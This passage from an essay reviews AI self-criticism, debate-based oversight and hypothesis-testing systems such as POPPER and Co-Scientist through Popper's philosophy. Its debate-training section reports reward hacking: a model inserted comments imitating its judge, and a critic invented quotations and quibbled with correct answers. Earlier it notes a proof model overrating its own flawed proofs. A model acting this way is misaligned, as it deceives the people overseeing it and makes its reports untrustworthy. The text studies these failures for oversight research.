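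When the researchers asked the model that writes the proofs to grade its own work, it tended to call a proof correct even if the verifier could easily find flaws in it. They therefore made honest self-assessment part of its reward. The model had to write a proof and then an analysis of that proof, and it earned

0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (score of the analysis)

The analysis scored well only if it predicted the verifier's verdict and described real faults. A worthless proof earned nothing if the analysis praised it, and 0.24 if the analysis accurately described its failure. A perfect proof that the model recognised as perfect earned 1. The model could best raise its reward by finding and fixing the faults before finishing.

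As the proof writer improved, its mistakes became harder to spot, so the researchers needed new examples to train the verifier. At first, mathematicians labelled these examples with the verifier's help. In the last two rounds, the models did all the labelling. They analysed each proof many times and kept the objections that most of the meta-verifier's checks confirmed. The researchers report that these labels agreed well with expert judgment.

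For the hardest problems, the finished model started by writing 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each. It then rewrote the best proofs using these analyses, favouring analyses that reported a fault. It repeated this for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Mathematicians graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates in which the best human entrant scored 90. When it failed to solve a problem, it could usually identify what was wrong with its proof.

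The mathematicians' grades are the strongest evidence because they came from people rather than models. They show that an answer that passed 64 checks was more likely to be right. Repeating a check helps catch flaws that the model has some chance of detecting each time, but not flaws that it cannot detect at all. Still, the title of the 2023 paper is now out of date, because Shao and colleagues showed that a model can correct its own reasoning without help at the time if people have first taught it to recognise faults.

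### Judging ideas without an answer key

A step in a proof either follows or it doesn't, but researchers also have to decide which ideas are worth pursuing, often long before anyone can know the outcome. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well models make that kind of judgment about AI safety research.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals in response to 45 questions. One question was what research would help when defences score well on a benchmark but new attacks still get through. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Each proposal had four reviewers, who scored it alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

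Baig and colleagues report that, before the discussions, researchers from different pairs preferred the same proposal 53 per cent of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Some disagreements were substantive, and others came from misreading a proposal. After the discussions, agreement was 49 per cent overall but 68 per cent for judgments in which a researcher had strong confidence, so confidence had become a better guide to agreement.

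For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that one confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would choose the same proposal 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60 per cent of the time, and the others ranged down to about 41 per cent. With 92 pairs, someone tossing a coin would usually score between 40 and 60 per cent, so even Fable 5 was barely distinguishable from guessing. With less thinking, at its lowest effort setting, it scored only 48 per cent. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of how well AI agents carry out tasks.

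Some of the errors were systematic. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the probability that models gave to a proposal by up to 25 percentage points. The models also put too much weight on how well a proposal answered its question, although they had been instructed not to. Fable 5 got 69 per cent right on the 74 pairs that came from different questions. If that figure and the overall 60 per cent come from the same runs, it got only about four of the other 18 pairs right, which is well below chance. Removing the question from the prompt improved the models' results on those 18 pairs by 17 points. In the terms of the formula, their criticism carried information about how well a proposal answered its question rather than about the quality they were meant to judge.

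One reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither side had a fair chance. The human judges spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and the models wrote little and could not search the web. A deeper problem for a Popperian is that nobody carried out the proposals, so a model that disagreed with the researchers may have had poor judgment or may have been right. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead compared proposals that models wrote from the literature up to 2025 with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This comparison has a similar drawback, because a daring idea that no one else had would count as a miss.

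Models do much better when they can test their ideas against the world, or at least against a benchmark. Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, had models design experiments on eight problems in AI development and draw conclusions from the results, while a separate program wrote the code. To reach the same score, the best human experts needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing for their experiments as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, though the estimate is uncertain (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37). Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents benchmarks for ten faults in models, such as deception. The agents' best training methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers. In both studies the models could drop ideas that scored badly, whereas in TASTE they had only the text of the proposals and what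 they already knew.

### Scoring an explanation by its text

Dalal, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models*, tried to automate the criticism of explanations. They cite both Popper and Deutsch, and treat the language model as a "conjecture device" whose output other programs can criticise. Their questions ask for the more plausible of two causes or effects of some event. For each option the model writes an explanation in if-then steps, and a scoring program called IBE-Eval measures four things:

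- Consistency: whether a logic program can derive the conclusion from the premise using the steps.
- Parsimony: how few steps the derivation needs, and how few nouns the explanation adds to those in the question.
- Coherence: how strongly the "if" part of each step supports the "then" part, as another trained network judges it.
- Uncertainty: how many hedges such as "probably" and "might" the explanation contains.

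A simple formula, fitted to a few examples, combines these into one score. The higher-scoring explanation belonged to the right answer up to 77 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. On the same questions, GPT-3.5 acting as judge chose the right answer 59 per cent of the time, and people did so 95 per cent of the time. The models were small or early (GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 2), so their gap to people is weak evidence about current models.

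On its own, consistency picked the right answer only 51 to 55 per cent of the time, because the models could build a valid argument for either option. Of the separate criteria, hedging was the best predictor overall. It is a useful sign of a weak explanation, but removing words such as "probably" does not improve the explanation.

Dalal and colleagues list hardness to vary among the marks of a good explanation, but IBE-Eval doesn't measure it. Deutsch's example of the seasons shows what this leaves out. The Persephone myth could pass for consistent, since winter follows from Demeter's grief once we grant that her grief makes the world cold. Counting new nouns would penalise the myth for its gods, but it would also penalise the scientific explanation for its axis, orbit and hemispheres. "It is cold in winter because winter is the cold season" would score better than either. (Dalal and colleagues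 checked for such empty explanations and found that they made up only about 2 per cent of the models' output.) A program could try to measure hardness to vary by changing one detail at a time, such as the angle of the tilt, and checking whether the conclusion still follows. It would have to check the conclusions that matter, because the myth fails only when it is applied to places like Australia, where it is summer during the northern winter.

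A coherent explanation may also be wrong about what it describes. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had language models improve the settings of a compiler (which translates source code into machine instructions) and of programs that train neural networks. With the compiler, where the models could observe little of what went on inside the machine, their changes succeeded more often than their explanations were correct, by 31 percentage points. With the training programs, where they could observe much more, the gap was 30 points in the opposite direction. The explanations were coherent in both cases. Two tasks cannot establish a general pattern, but they show that a critic that sees only the text can approve a false account of why something worked.

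### Where self-criticism meets the five questions, and where it doesn't

Self-criticism does best on the third question, whether a failure comes with a reason that shapes the next guess. The network that played Odeen never learned which structure had contradicted its rule, and AlphaEvolve's models kept restoring lines they had already deleted. But DeepSeek's model receives a written objection to a particular step and rewrites the proof to meet it. This is close to what Popper meant by error elimination. The meta-verifier also checks whether the objection is real.

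It is harder to make a critic independent of the author when both share the same weights. The mathematicians' scores gave DeepSeek's verifier some independence because they came from outside the model, but the verifier had less outside input once the models began labelling their own training data. Scoring code like AlphaEvolve's avoids this problem, but it can check only what someone can state exactly.

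These studies show more about how models eliminate errors than about how they conjecture. The competition problems already had solutions, although the model wrote its own proofs. The only guess the model in TASTE made was its choice between two proposals.

None of the models questioned the standard they worked to. The meta-verifier criticises the verifier's criticism, but it follows grading rules that people wrote, and the researchers, not the models, noticed that a verifier could earn full marks for invented faults. Models are also still weak at choosing problems. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

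An answer survives self-criticism when the model can find no more faults in it. If the answer is a proof and the model is a good critic, this is good evidence that the theorem is true, though a reader may follow every step of a valid proof and still not see why the result is true. It is much weaker evidence for an explanation of something in the world, because a false explanation can have no internal faults and the model can check it only against its own knowledge.

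## Debate between models

A model that reviews its own answer can miss a mistake for the same reason it made it. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having a second model argue against the first in front of a human judge, who decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. They aimed to let people supervise AI systems on questions too hard for people to answer alone.

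### The rules of the game

The two debaters, usually called Alice and Bob, each state an answer to a question. They then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit, and the judge picks one of them as the winner. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, training models to win debates should make them honest, and the trained models can then answer questions without a debate.

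In one example, someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge hears only one of the many lines of argument that bear on the choice, and can trust it only if both debaters argued as well as they could. Similarly, a beginner at the board game Go can get a good idea of which of two professionals is stronger by watching them play, without being able to assess any of their moves.

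Irving and colleagues compared debate with results in complexity theory, which sorts problems by the computing resources they require. Suppose the judge is a program that can do only quick calculations. Alone, it can solve only easy problems. If a model supplies an answer, the judge can also solve problems whose answers are hard to find but quick to check, such as finding the factors of 8,051. If two perfect debaters argue over many rounds, it can solve any problem in the class PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, even if the calculation takes an extremely long time.

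For example, suppose Alice claims there are 173 primes up to 1,024. There are actually 172, with 97 in the lower half of the range and 75 in the upper half. The judge asks Alice for the count in each half. Her two figures have to add up to 173, so at least one is wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then has to split that half and give a count for each part. After ten halvings they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Doubling the range adds only one round, so the judge could settle the count up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ in 1,000 rounds.

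Bob can point to the wrong half only if he knows the right count, and no computer could count the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ by any known method. The theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can exploit this. A quick test can show that a 600-digit number is not prime without revealing any of its factors. Suppose Alice claims that such a number is prime. She splits her claim into two parts, that the number has no factor below some number X and that it has none from X upward. Bob knows that at least one part is false, but he may not be able to tell which without factoring the number.

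Here Bob could still win by presenting the test. But in a long argument about physics or policy, the honest case may be as long as the dishonest one. Each debater can then say that the other's argument must contain a mistake somewhere, and the judge can't tell who is right. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose naturally in early experiments where people debated physics questions.

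*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate to deal with obfuscation. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, only says how probable each one is. Alice then picks one claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that claim. If neither can find a flaw, Bob wins.

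A simplified bet shows why this protects him. Suppose Alice's argument has 20 steps, exactly one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives every step a probability of 0.95. Alice picks a step and bets that it is true. She gains 0.05 if she is right and loses 0.95 if she is wrong. If she bet once on each step, she would win 19 × 0.05 = 0.95 and lose 0.95, so on average she gains nothing. If all 20 steps were true, she would gain 0.05 every time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice cannot exploit, using not much more computing power than she does.

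An honest Alice can also lose. Suppose all 20 steps are true and Bob again gives each one a probability of 0.95. If her conclusion needs every step and he treats them as independent, its probability is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, even though he has understated the probability of each step only slightly. The protocol therefore rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, and its guarantee for honest provers covers only stable ones, whose conclusions do not depend on small changes in the probabilities of their steps. A long chain of inferences can fail this condition, while a program backed by many overlapping tests may meet it.

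Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained two copies of a small language model, with about one billion weights, to play prover and estimator on reading-comprehension questions. The copies learned strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between what the theory rewards and what models can learn in training. A model that small may also be unable to play either role well, so the result is weak evidence about how larger models would do.

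### How well judges decide

In many early experiments, the judge answered questions about a story that only the debaters could read and quote from. Debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve judges' accuracy, according to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had more success with debates between language models. Human judges answered 88 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 60 per cent without help, and weaker models acting as judges answered 76 per cent correctly, compared with 48 per cent.

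Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites a finding that judges agree more often with stronger advisers, which makes the judges less accurate. Debate partly avoids this problem, but its advantage over consultancy shrinks when the judge can also read the story being debated. Some of the early gains may therefore have come from debaters quoting useful passages.

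In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technical topics, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules), in three turns of up to 100 words each. The researchers hid no text from the judges. They chose the 507 human judges so that about half started with a false belief about the topic. They also tested model judges and, in the runs shown here, gave them no belief beforehand.

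| Judge and method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The human result is encouraging but weaker than it looks. Judges had two options, so those who merely came to doubt their first answer and guessed would have risen from 41 to 50 per cent. In a group of about 90 people, 57.6 per cent is not clearly better than guessing. The results for models varied widely. The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 could be chance, but the drop for Gemma, a small model, was statistically significant.

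Judges also respond to style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read debates about detective stories, in which one side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as jargon, padding or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, whether or not it was right. The researchers used only versions that had changed the verdict of at least one model judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. But training a model to win debates would also select for rhetoric that changes verdicts.

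Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate works. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In three of five combinations of models, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, on a measure that counts right and wrong solutions equally. There, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. For example, a critic could give an input on which the program failed, and the judge could work through it. In the other two combinations, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge treated its objection as testimony and did less checking than before. Most of the benefit came from the first critique, and further rounds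 of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

### Training models to win

In most of these experiments, the models debated without being trained to do so. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge that scored its answers. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, and its score kept rising while its accuracy fell. It inserted comments written to look like the judge's own, and by 60 per cent of the way through training it did so almost every time.

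The researchers then trained the same model to play both Alice, who solved the problem, and Bob, who was rewarded more the less the judge believed Alice. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 without Bob and 77.3 when an answer key replaced the judge. Her accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued, which matters more because in real uses without an answer key, nobody would know when to stop training.

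Debate can reduce cheating by the model that answers, Alice, while encouraging it in the critic, Bob. In early trials without a word limit, Bob won almost every debate by writing at length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle mistake. With an even weaker judge, Bob made up quotations from Alice's solution. One version of the instructions told Bob to confirm correct solutions, but Bob learned to quibble with them anyway because the reward favoured it.

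### When models talk until they agree

"Debate" also refers to a practice without a judge. Several models, often copies of one model, answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again, then vote after a few rounds. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated the effect of discussion from the effect of voting. On seven tests, a single copy of the small model Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.1 per cent. Five copies averaged 76.9 per cent when they voted on their first answers without discussion, 73.8 per cent after two rounds of discussion and 70.5 per cent after five.

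To explain this, Choi and colleagues treat a model's belief as an urn of coloured balls. If the urn holds three white balls for the right answer and two black balls for a wrong one, the model gives the right answer with probability 3/5 = 0.6. Whenever the model reads another model's answer, it adds a ball of the matching colour.

Now suppose it reads one answer from a copy that is also right 60 per cent of the time. With probability 0.6 it adds a white ball and its belief in the right answer rises to 4/6. With probability 0.4 it adds a black one and the belief falls to 3/6. On average the new belief is

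0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6

which is where it started. The same holds for any numbers. If a of n balls are white, the belief is p = a/n. After the model reads m answers, each right with probability p, the expected belief is

(a + mp) / (n + m) = (np + mp) / (n + m) = p

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value, such as a gambler's fortune in a fair game. In any single discussion the models may move toward the truth or away from it, but over many discussions these movements cancel out. This result holds only if the other models are, on average, exactly as likely to be right as the model that reads their answers.

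Voting can be more accurate than relying on a single model. If five models answer independently and each is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority of them is right 68 per cent of the time. Discussion can destroy this advantage by making their answers alike. If the models always ended up unanimous, the vote would be right only as often as a single model. Voting can also amplify errors. If there are two options and each of five independent models is right 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right only 32 per cent of the time. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) notes that the guarantee behind majority voting fails when the voters share the same errors, which copies of one model often do.

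### A reason is more than a vote

The urn gains one ball per answer, whether the answer is right or wrong and whatever argument comes with it, so every message counts only as a vote. This assumption fails when a message contains a reason that the reader can check. If four models answer that 8,051 is prime and a fifth answers that it equals 83 × 97, a reader can confirm the fifth answer by multiplying, without counting votes.

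In the urn, this means that right answers add more balls than wrong ones. Suppose a right answer tends to survive checking and adds three white balls, while a wrong one still adds a single black ball. Starting again from three white and two black, the expected belief after one message is

0.6 × 6/8 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.45 + 0.2 = 0.65

and it tends to rise with each further message. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, give the exact condition. Checking raises belief in the right answer only if the share of the new evidence that favours that answer is larger than the model's current belief in it. If the belief is already 0.6, a check that gives 55 per cent of its weight to the right answer lowers it. Raising that belief is not always enough for a correct minority to win, because its extra evidence has to outweigh the majority's whole lead.

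Other signals can also move models' beliefs toward the truth. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that stated confidence does this if models are more confident when they are right. Choi and colleagues demonstrated the principle by keeping every correct answer unchanged once a model had given it. In five-round discussions, this raised accuracy on a logic test from 50 to 68 per cent. The method can't be used in practice because it requires the answer key, as did some of the early successes of self-correction.

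In Choi and colleagues' experiments, the models read one another's responses, but their average accuracy hardly changed from round to round. Reading another model's reasons helps only if the model checks them, and newer models may be better at this. Zhao and colleagues found that discussion brought little gain for a small Qwen model from 2024 but a lasting gain for a small model from 2025. The newer model averaged 74.8 per cent with discussion and 71.6 per cent with a vote among 20 answers, though much of the difference came from one set of 60 questions on moral scenarios.

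By contrast, pressure to agree lowered accuracy when Carro and colleagues had panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss a debate they had read. When the panels had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49 to 44 per cent. Even without that rule, judges who alone held the right answer gave it up 26 per cent of the time, while those who alone held the wrong one corrected it only 18 per cent of the time. Discussion did help panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, whose accuracy rose from 58 to 64 per cent.

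### Objectivity without impartial debaters

Debate resembles Popper's philosophy in that one side's whole task is to find errors in what the other says, but several of its rules conflict with how he thought criticism should work. In many experiments the researchers decide which answer each debater defends, so half of the debaters argue for something false. Irving and colleagues let debaters choose their answers, but a debater who then switches to a different answer loses, whereas Popper thought knowledge grows when people give up a refuted idea for a better one.

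A defender of debate can reply that Popper never relied on individuals being impartial. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he argued that scientists are often partial to their own ideas, and that science is objective because other people can criticise those ideas in public, in a common language and with experiments that anyone can repeat. He rejected the view that thinkers can be objective only if they free themselves from the prejudices of their social position, which he thought scientists would never manage to do.

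Popper imagined Robinson Crusoe alone on his island with laboratories and observatories, writing papers whose results agree with those of real science. Popper denied that this would be fully scientific, because nobody but Crusoe could check the results or correct the prejudices that came from his particular history. Crusoe also had no one to explain his work to, so no one could show him where it was unclear. A model is in a similar position when it alone checks its answers.

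Popper saw some use in defending a theory stubbornly, because scientists who abandoned it at the first difficulty would never find out how strong it was. On this view, assigning a debater to the losing side is no worse than having a lawyer defend an unpopular client, and it ensures that somebody looks for that side's best case.

This is a good answer to the complaint about assigned sides, but it doesn't cover everything Popper meant by public criticism. When Alice and Bob share the same weights, they share many of the same prejudices, so their exchange is closer to Crusoe arguing with himself than to a scientific community. No outsider can raise an objection that neither of them thought of. The verdict is also final. A later court could overrule Popper's jury, but in training each verdict immediately becomes a score that changes the weights, so a wrong verdict trains the model to repeat whatever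 persuaded the judge.

The history of prover-estimator debate shows that public critics can help repair an idea as well as find fault with it. The main theorem in an early version of the paper contained an error that came from the definition of stability. Three outside researchers found the error, repaired the definition and became co-authors. In a zero-sum game, they would have won by finding the error and had no reason to repair it.

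*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tests a more cooperative alternative to debate, in which two advisers work through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to defeat each other. On average, this method did 6.3 per cent better than debate with the weakest judges, but about 3 per cent worse with stronger judges. The stronger judges may have learned something from the conflict itself.

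### Debate and the five questions

Debate is mainly a way of choosing among guesses. In most of these experiments, both answers were supplied in advance. If no model in a group proposes the right answer at the start, discussion usually doesn't produce it. Zhao and colleagues therefore select models that tend to get different questions right, which makes the right answer more likely to be among the guesses the models then criticize.

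A guess is more likely to be eliminated when an opponent criticizes it than when its author reviews it. This check is independent of both debaters if the judge runs a program on the critic's counterexample, but it depends on both if the judge goes by the tone of the argument.

A debater who objects to an answer states what is wrong with it, so the objection could shape the next guess, much as Popper's third step leads to the fourth. Groups of models that revise their answers can use objections this way. In a contest, the losing model can use them only through training, which reduces the whole exchange to a number.

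The debaters cannot change the standard the judge uses, although they sometimes dispute the question. Kenton and colleagues saw Alice declare some problems flawed and Bob complain that a problem did not specify whether its numbers were real or complex. Either objection could be a legitimate criticism of the standard, but both models objected in order to win. The researchers, not the debaters, noticed that the judge favoured long answers, and they added the word limit.

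A debate usually produces a verdict on an answer. At the end of the dispute over primes, the judge has good reason to accept 172 but has seen only a few of the counts and has learned nothing about why primes are distributed as they are. Debate could also test explanations. One model would propose an explanation, and the other would try to change a detail and show that the altered version explains just as much. The second model would win easily against the myth of Persephone as an explanation of the seasons, but it should fail against the tilt of the Earth's axis. None of these experiments gave the debaters this task.

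## Systems that test hypotheses by experiment

The judges in these debates were people or models, and a good arguer can mislead either. Rhetoric doesn't change a laboratory measurement, although people can still misread the result. Two well-known AI systems use experimental data differently. POPPER checks a hypothesis that somebody else supplies against existing data. Google's Co-Scientist proposes hypotheses, which scientists then test on living cells.

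### Betting against "no effect"

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a system named after the philosopher. A user gives it a hypothesis such as "the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2", a protein that immune cells use as a signal. A design agent, which is a language model with instructions for this task, works out something the data should show if the hypothesis is true. For example, people with rare variants of ZAP70 should differ from others in traits that depend on interleukin-2. The agent also states the null hypothesis, that no such difference exists. Another model checks that the test is relevant, and then an execution agent writes and runs the code and reports a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true. The design agent sees how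 the data tables are laid out but cannot analyse them, so it can't fit a test to a pattern it has already found.

POPPER usually needs several tests, so it converts each p-value into an e-value, a measure of evidence that can be multiplied. One version of the formula is

e = 0.5 / √p

A p-value of 1 gives an e-value of 0.5, a p-value of 0.25 gives 1, and smaller p-values give more. POPPER rejects the null hypothesis as soon as the product of the e-values reaches 1/α, where α is the highest rate of false alarms the user will accept. If α is 0.05, the product has to reach 20. Suppose three tests give p-values of 0.05, 0.02 and 0.10. The product is then

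2.24 × 3.54 × 1.58 ≈ 12.5

which is not enough. A fourth test with a p-value of 0.04 multiplies it by 2.5, to about 31, and POPPER stops and declares the hypothesis validated.

If the null hypothesis is true, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and 0.5/√p averages 1 over that range. The product therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and plays only fair games. At most one in 20 such gamblers can ever reach £20, since otherwise their average would exceed £1. So POPPER can stop as soon as the evidence looks strong enough, although stopping this way would raise the error rate of most ordinary tests.

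Huang and colleagues tested the system with α set at 0.1. Their true hypotheses were 86 published findings from six fields (a collection called DiscoveryBench) and 20 links between genes and interleukin-2 that laboratory screens had found. They made false hypotheses by shuffling columns of the data, which destroys any relationship between the columns.

| Version | False accepted, DiscoveryBench | False accepted, interleukin-2 | True accepted, DiscoveryBench | True accepted, interleukin-2 |
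|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% | 8.2% | 63.8% | 58.0% |
| Without the relevance check | 13.4% | 34.0% | 61.0% | 89.7% |
| With an older way of combining p-values | 31.1% | 26.4% | 74.1% | 80.0% |
| With a weaker language model | 23.0% | 78.0% | 84.4% | 83.5% |

The standard version, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed close to the 10 per cent limit. The other rows show how much that depends on the models. The mathematical guarantee assumes that if the main hypothesis is false, the null hypothesis of every test is true, and POPPER relies entirely on language models to enforce this. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, it accepted 78 per cent of the false hypotheses about interleukin-2.

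Nine computational biologists also tested 18 of the interleukin-2 hypotheses, two each. POPPER was 9.7 times as fast and ran 2.5 times as many statistical tests. Its error rate and power (the share of true hypotheses it accepted) did not differ significantly from theirs. But the comparison included only nine true and nine false hypotheses, so it could have detected only a very large difference.

Shuffling also makes the false hypotheses unusually easy to reject. In real data, two things often vary together because a third causes both, and shuffling removes these misleading correlations along with the genuine ones. The measured error rates therefore don't measure how often POPPER would accept a false causal claim that the data appear to support.

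Even a correct error rate is little help in estimating how many validated hypotheses are true. Suppose a language model writes 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. At roughly the rates above, POPPER would accept 60 of the true ones and 90 of the 900 false ones, so 90 of the 150 validated hypotheses would be false. Huang and colleagues note that if every hypothesis tested is false, every one that passes is false too.

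### Whether POPPER follows Popper

POPPER's method is much closer to confirmation than to what Popper wanted, which was for scientists to look for errors in the theories they favoured. The system tries to refute the null hypothesis, which nobody favours, and if it succeeds, it counts the favoured hypothesis as validated. According to its instructions, a good test should "serve as a strong evidence for the main hypothesis".

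A failed prediction also counts little against the favoured hypothesis. In the ZAP70 run, the first test found no more physical contact between the gene's protein and proteins involved in interleukin-2 signalling than expected by chance (p = 1), which only halved the product. The second test gave a p-value of 0.0088, the third could not be completed and the fourth gave 0.00047, so the product reached about 31, above the threshold of 10. POPPER did not have to explain why the first prediction had failed. When the product never reaches the threshold, POPPER's instructions require it to conclude "False", even though it misses about four in ten true hypotheses.

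The best defence of POPPER comes from Popper's own logic. The hypothesis that ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2 is only a claim that some effect exists, of unspecified size and mechanism, so no search could prove it false. The null hypothesis rules out every effect, which makes it the universal claim and the one that data can count against. Popper also called a test severe if the theory predicts a result that would be improbable if the theory were false, and a small p-value roughly measures that improbability. On this reading, the product of the e-values measures how well a hypothesis has survived severe tests, which is what Popper meant by corroboration.

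This defence justifies the procedure but not the word "validated". Evidence against "no effect" supports every hypothesis that predicts an effect, including the hypothesis that some other gene causes it. The defence also shows that the hypotheses are too vague for an experiment to refute. If a user claimed that switching off ZAP70 would cut interleukin-2 production by at least half, an experiment could refute the claim itself. POPPER's agents could look for such results, but its designers would have to change the agents' instructions.

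### A tournament of ideas

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes Co-Scientist, a team of agents built on Google's Gemini model that starts from a scientist's question. A generation agent searches the literature and drafts hypotheses, partly by staging debates. A reflection agent reviews them and can search the web. Gottweis and colleagues found that these searches stopped it from approving ideas that seemed new but were implausible. A ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs, an evolution agent improves the better ones, and a meta-review agent looks for patterns in the wins and losses and passes them on to the other agents.

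The ranking uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. The winner of each comparison takes points from the loser, and takes more if the loser had the higher rating. In the standard formula, the chance that A beats B is

1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400))

so a lead of 200 points means winning about 76 per cent of the time. Over 203 research goals, the ratings of new hypotheses rose the longer Co-Scientist ran. On 15 problems set by biomedical experts, its hypotheses eventually scored higher than the experts' own best guesses.

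A model judged these comparisons, so Google Research calls the rising score "self-rated quality". The results were much less impressive when experts judged the output for 11 of the 15 problems. They ranked Co-Scientist against three ordinary language models from best (1) to worst (4), and its average rank was 2.36, barely better than the average of 2.5 for all four systems. A similar system, *EvoScientist* (2026), has Gemini compare each pair of ideas twice, with the order swapped to reduce bias. Gemini judges them on novelty, feasibility, relevance and clarity, but an idea can do well on all four and still be false. Models also predicted experts' choices between research proposals poorly in *TASTE*, so a high rating is at most a reason to test an idea.

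### Five targets in human liver tissue

Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, tested some of Co-Scientist's hypotheses. Liver fibrosis is scarring that develops when an injured liver produces too much collagen. The team asked Co-Scientist how fibrosis might depend on epigenomic changes, which alter gene activity without altering the DNA sequence. Co-Scientist suggested blocking three targets: HDAC enzymes, the enzyme DNMT1 and the protein BRD4. For comparison, Gary Peltz, the Stanford scientist who led the work, chose two targets from the literature, EZH2 and SMARCA2/4.

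The researchers grew thousands of tiny pieces of human liver tissue from stem cells. They added a drug along with TGFβ, a signal that triggers scarring, and measured the glow of a marker in the collagen-producing cells. Vorinostat, a cancer drug that blocks HDACs, prevented scarring without harming the cells, and so did all three drugs that block BRD4. The DNMT1 drug didn't prevent scarring and was toxic. Neither of the drugs for Peltz's targets worked.

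Two of Co-Scientist's three targets worked, and neither of Peltz's two did. This is promising, but it is weak evidence that Co-Scientist chooses targets better than Peltz. If two of the five targets work and three of the five are assigned to Co-Scientist at random, it gets both working targets 30% of the time.

Drugs that block EZH2 had reduced liver fibrosis in two mouse models, so anyone who reviewed the proposals from the literature, scientist or model, had good reason to rate EZH2 highly. The experiment in human tissue gave the opposite result. A tournament could not have revealed this, because nothing in the literature indicated that the drug would fail.

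Such a refutation still depends on assumptions, as Popper recognised. The tissue contains no immune cells, so an EZH2 drug that works through the immune system could help a mouse but fail in the dish. Or mice and people may differ. Either way, biologists now have a more specific problem, which is P2 in Popper's schema.

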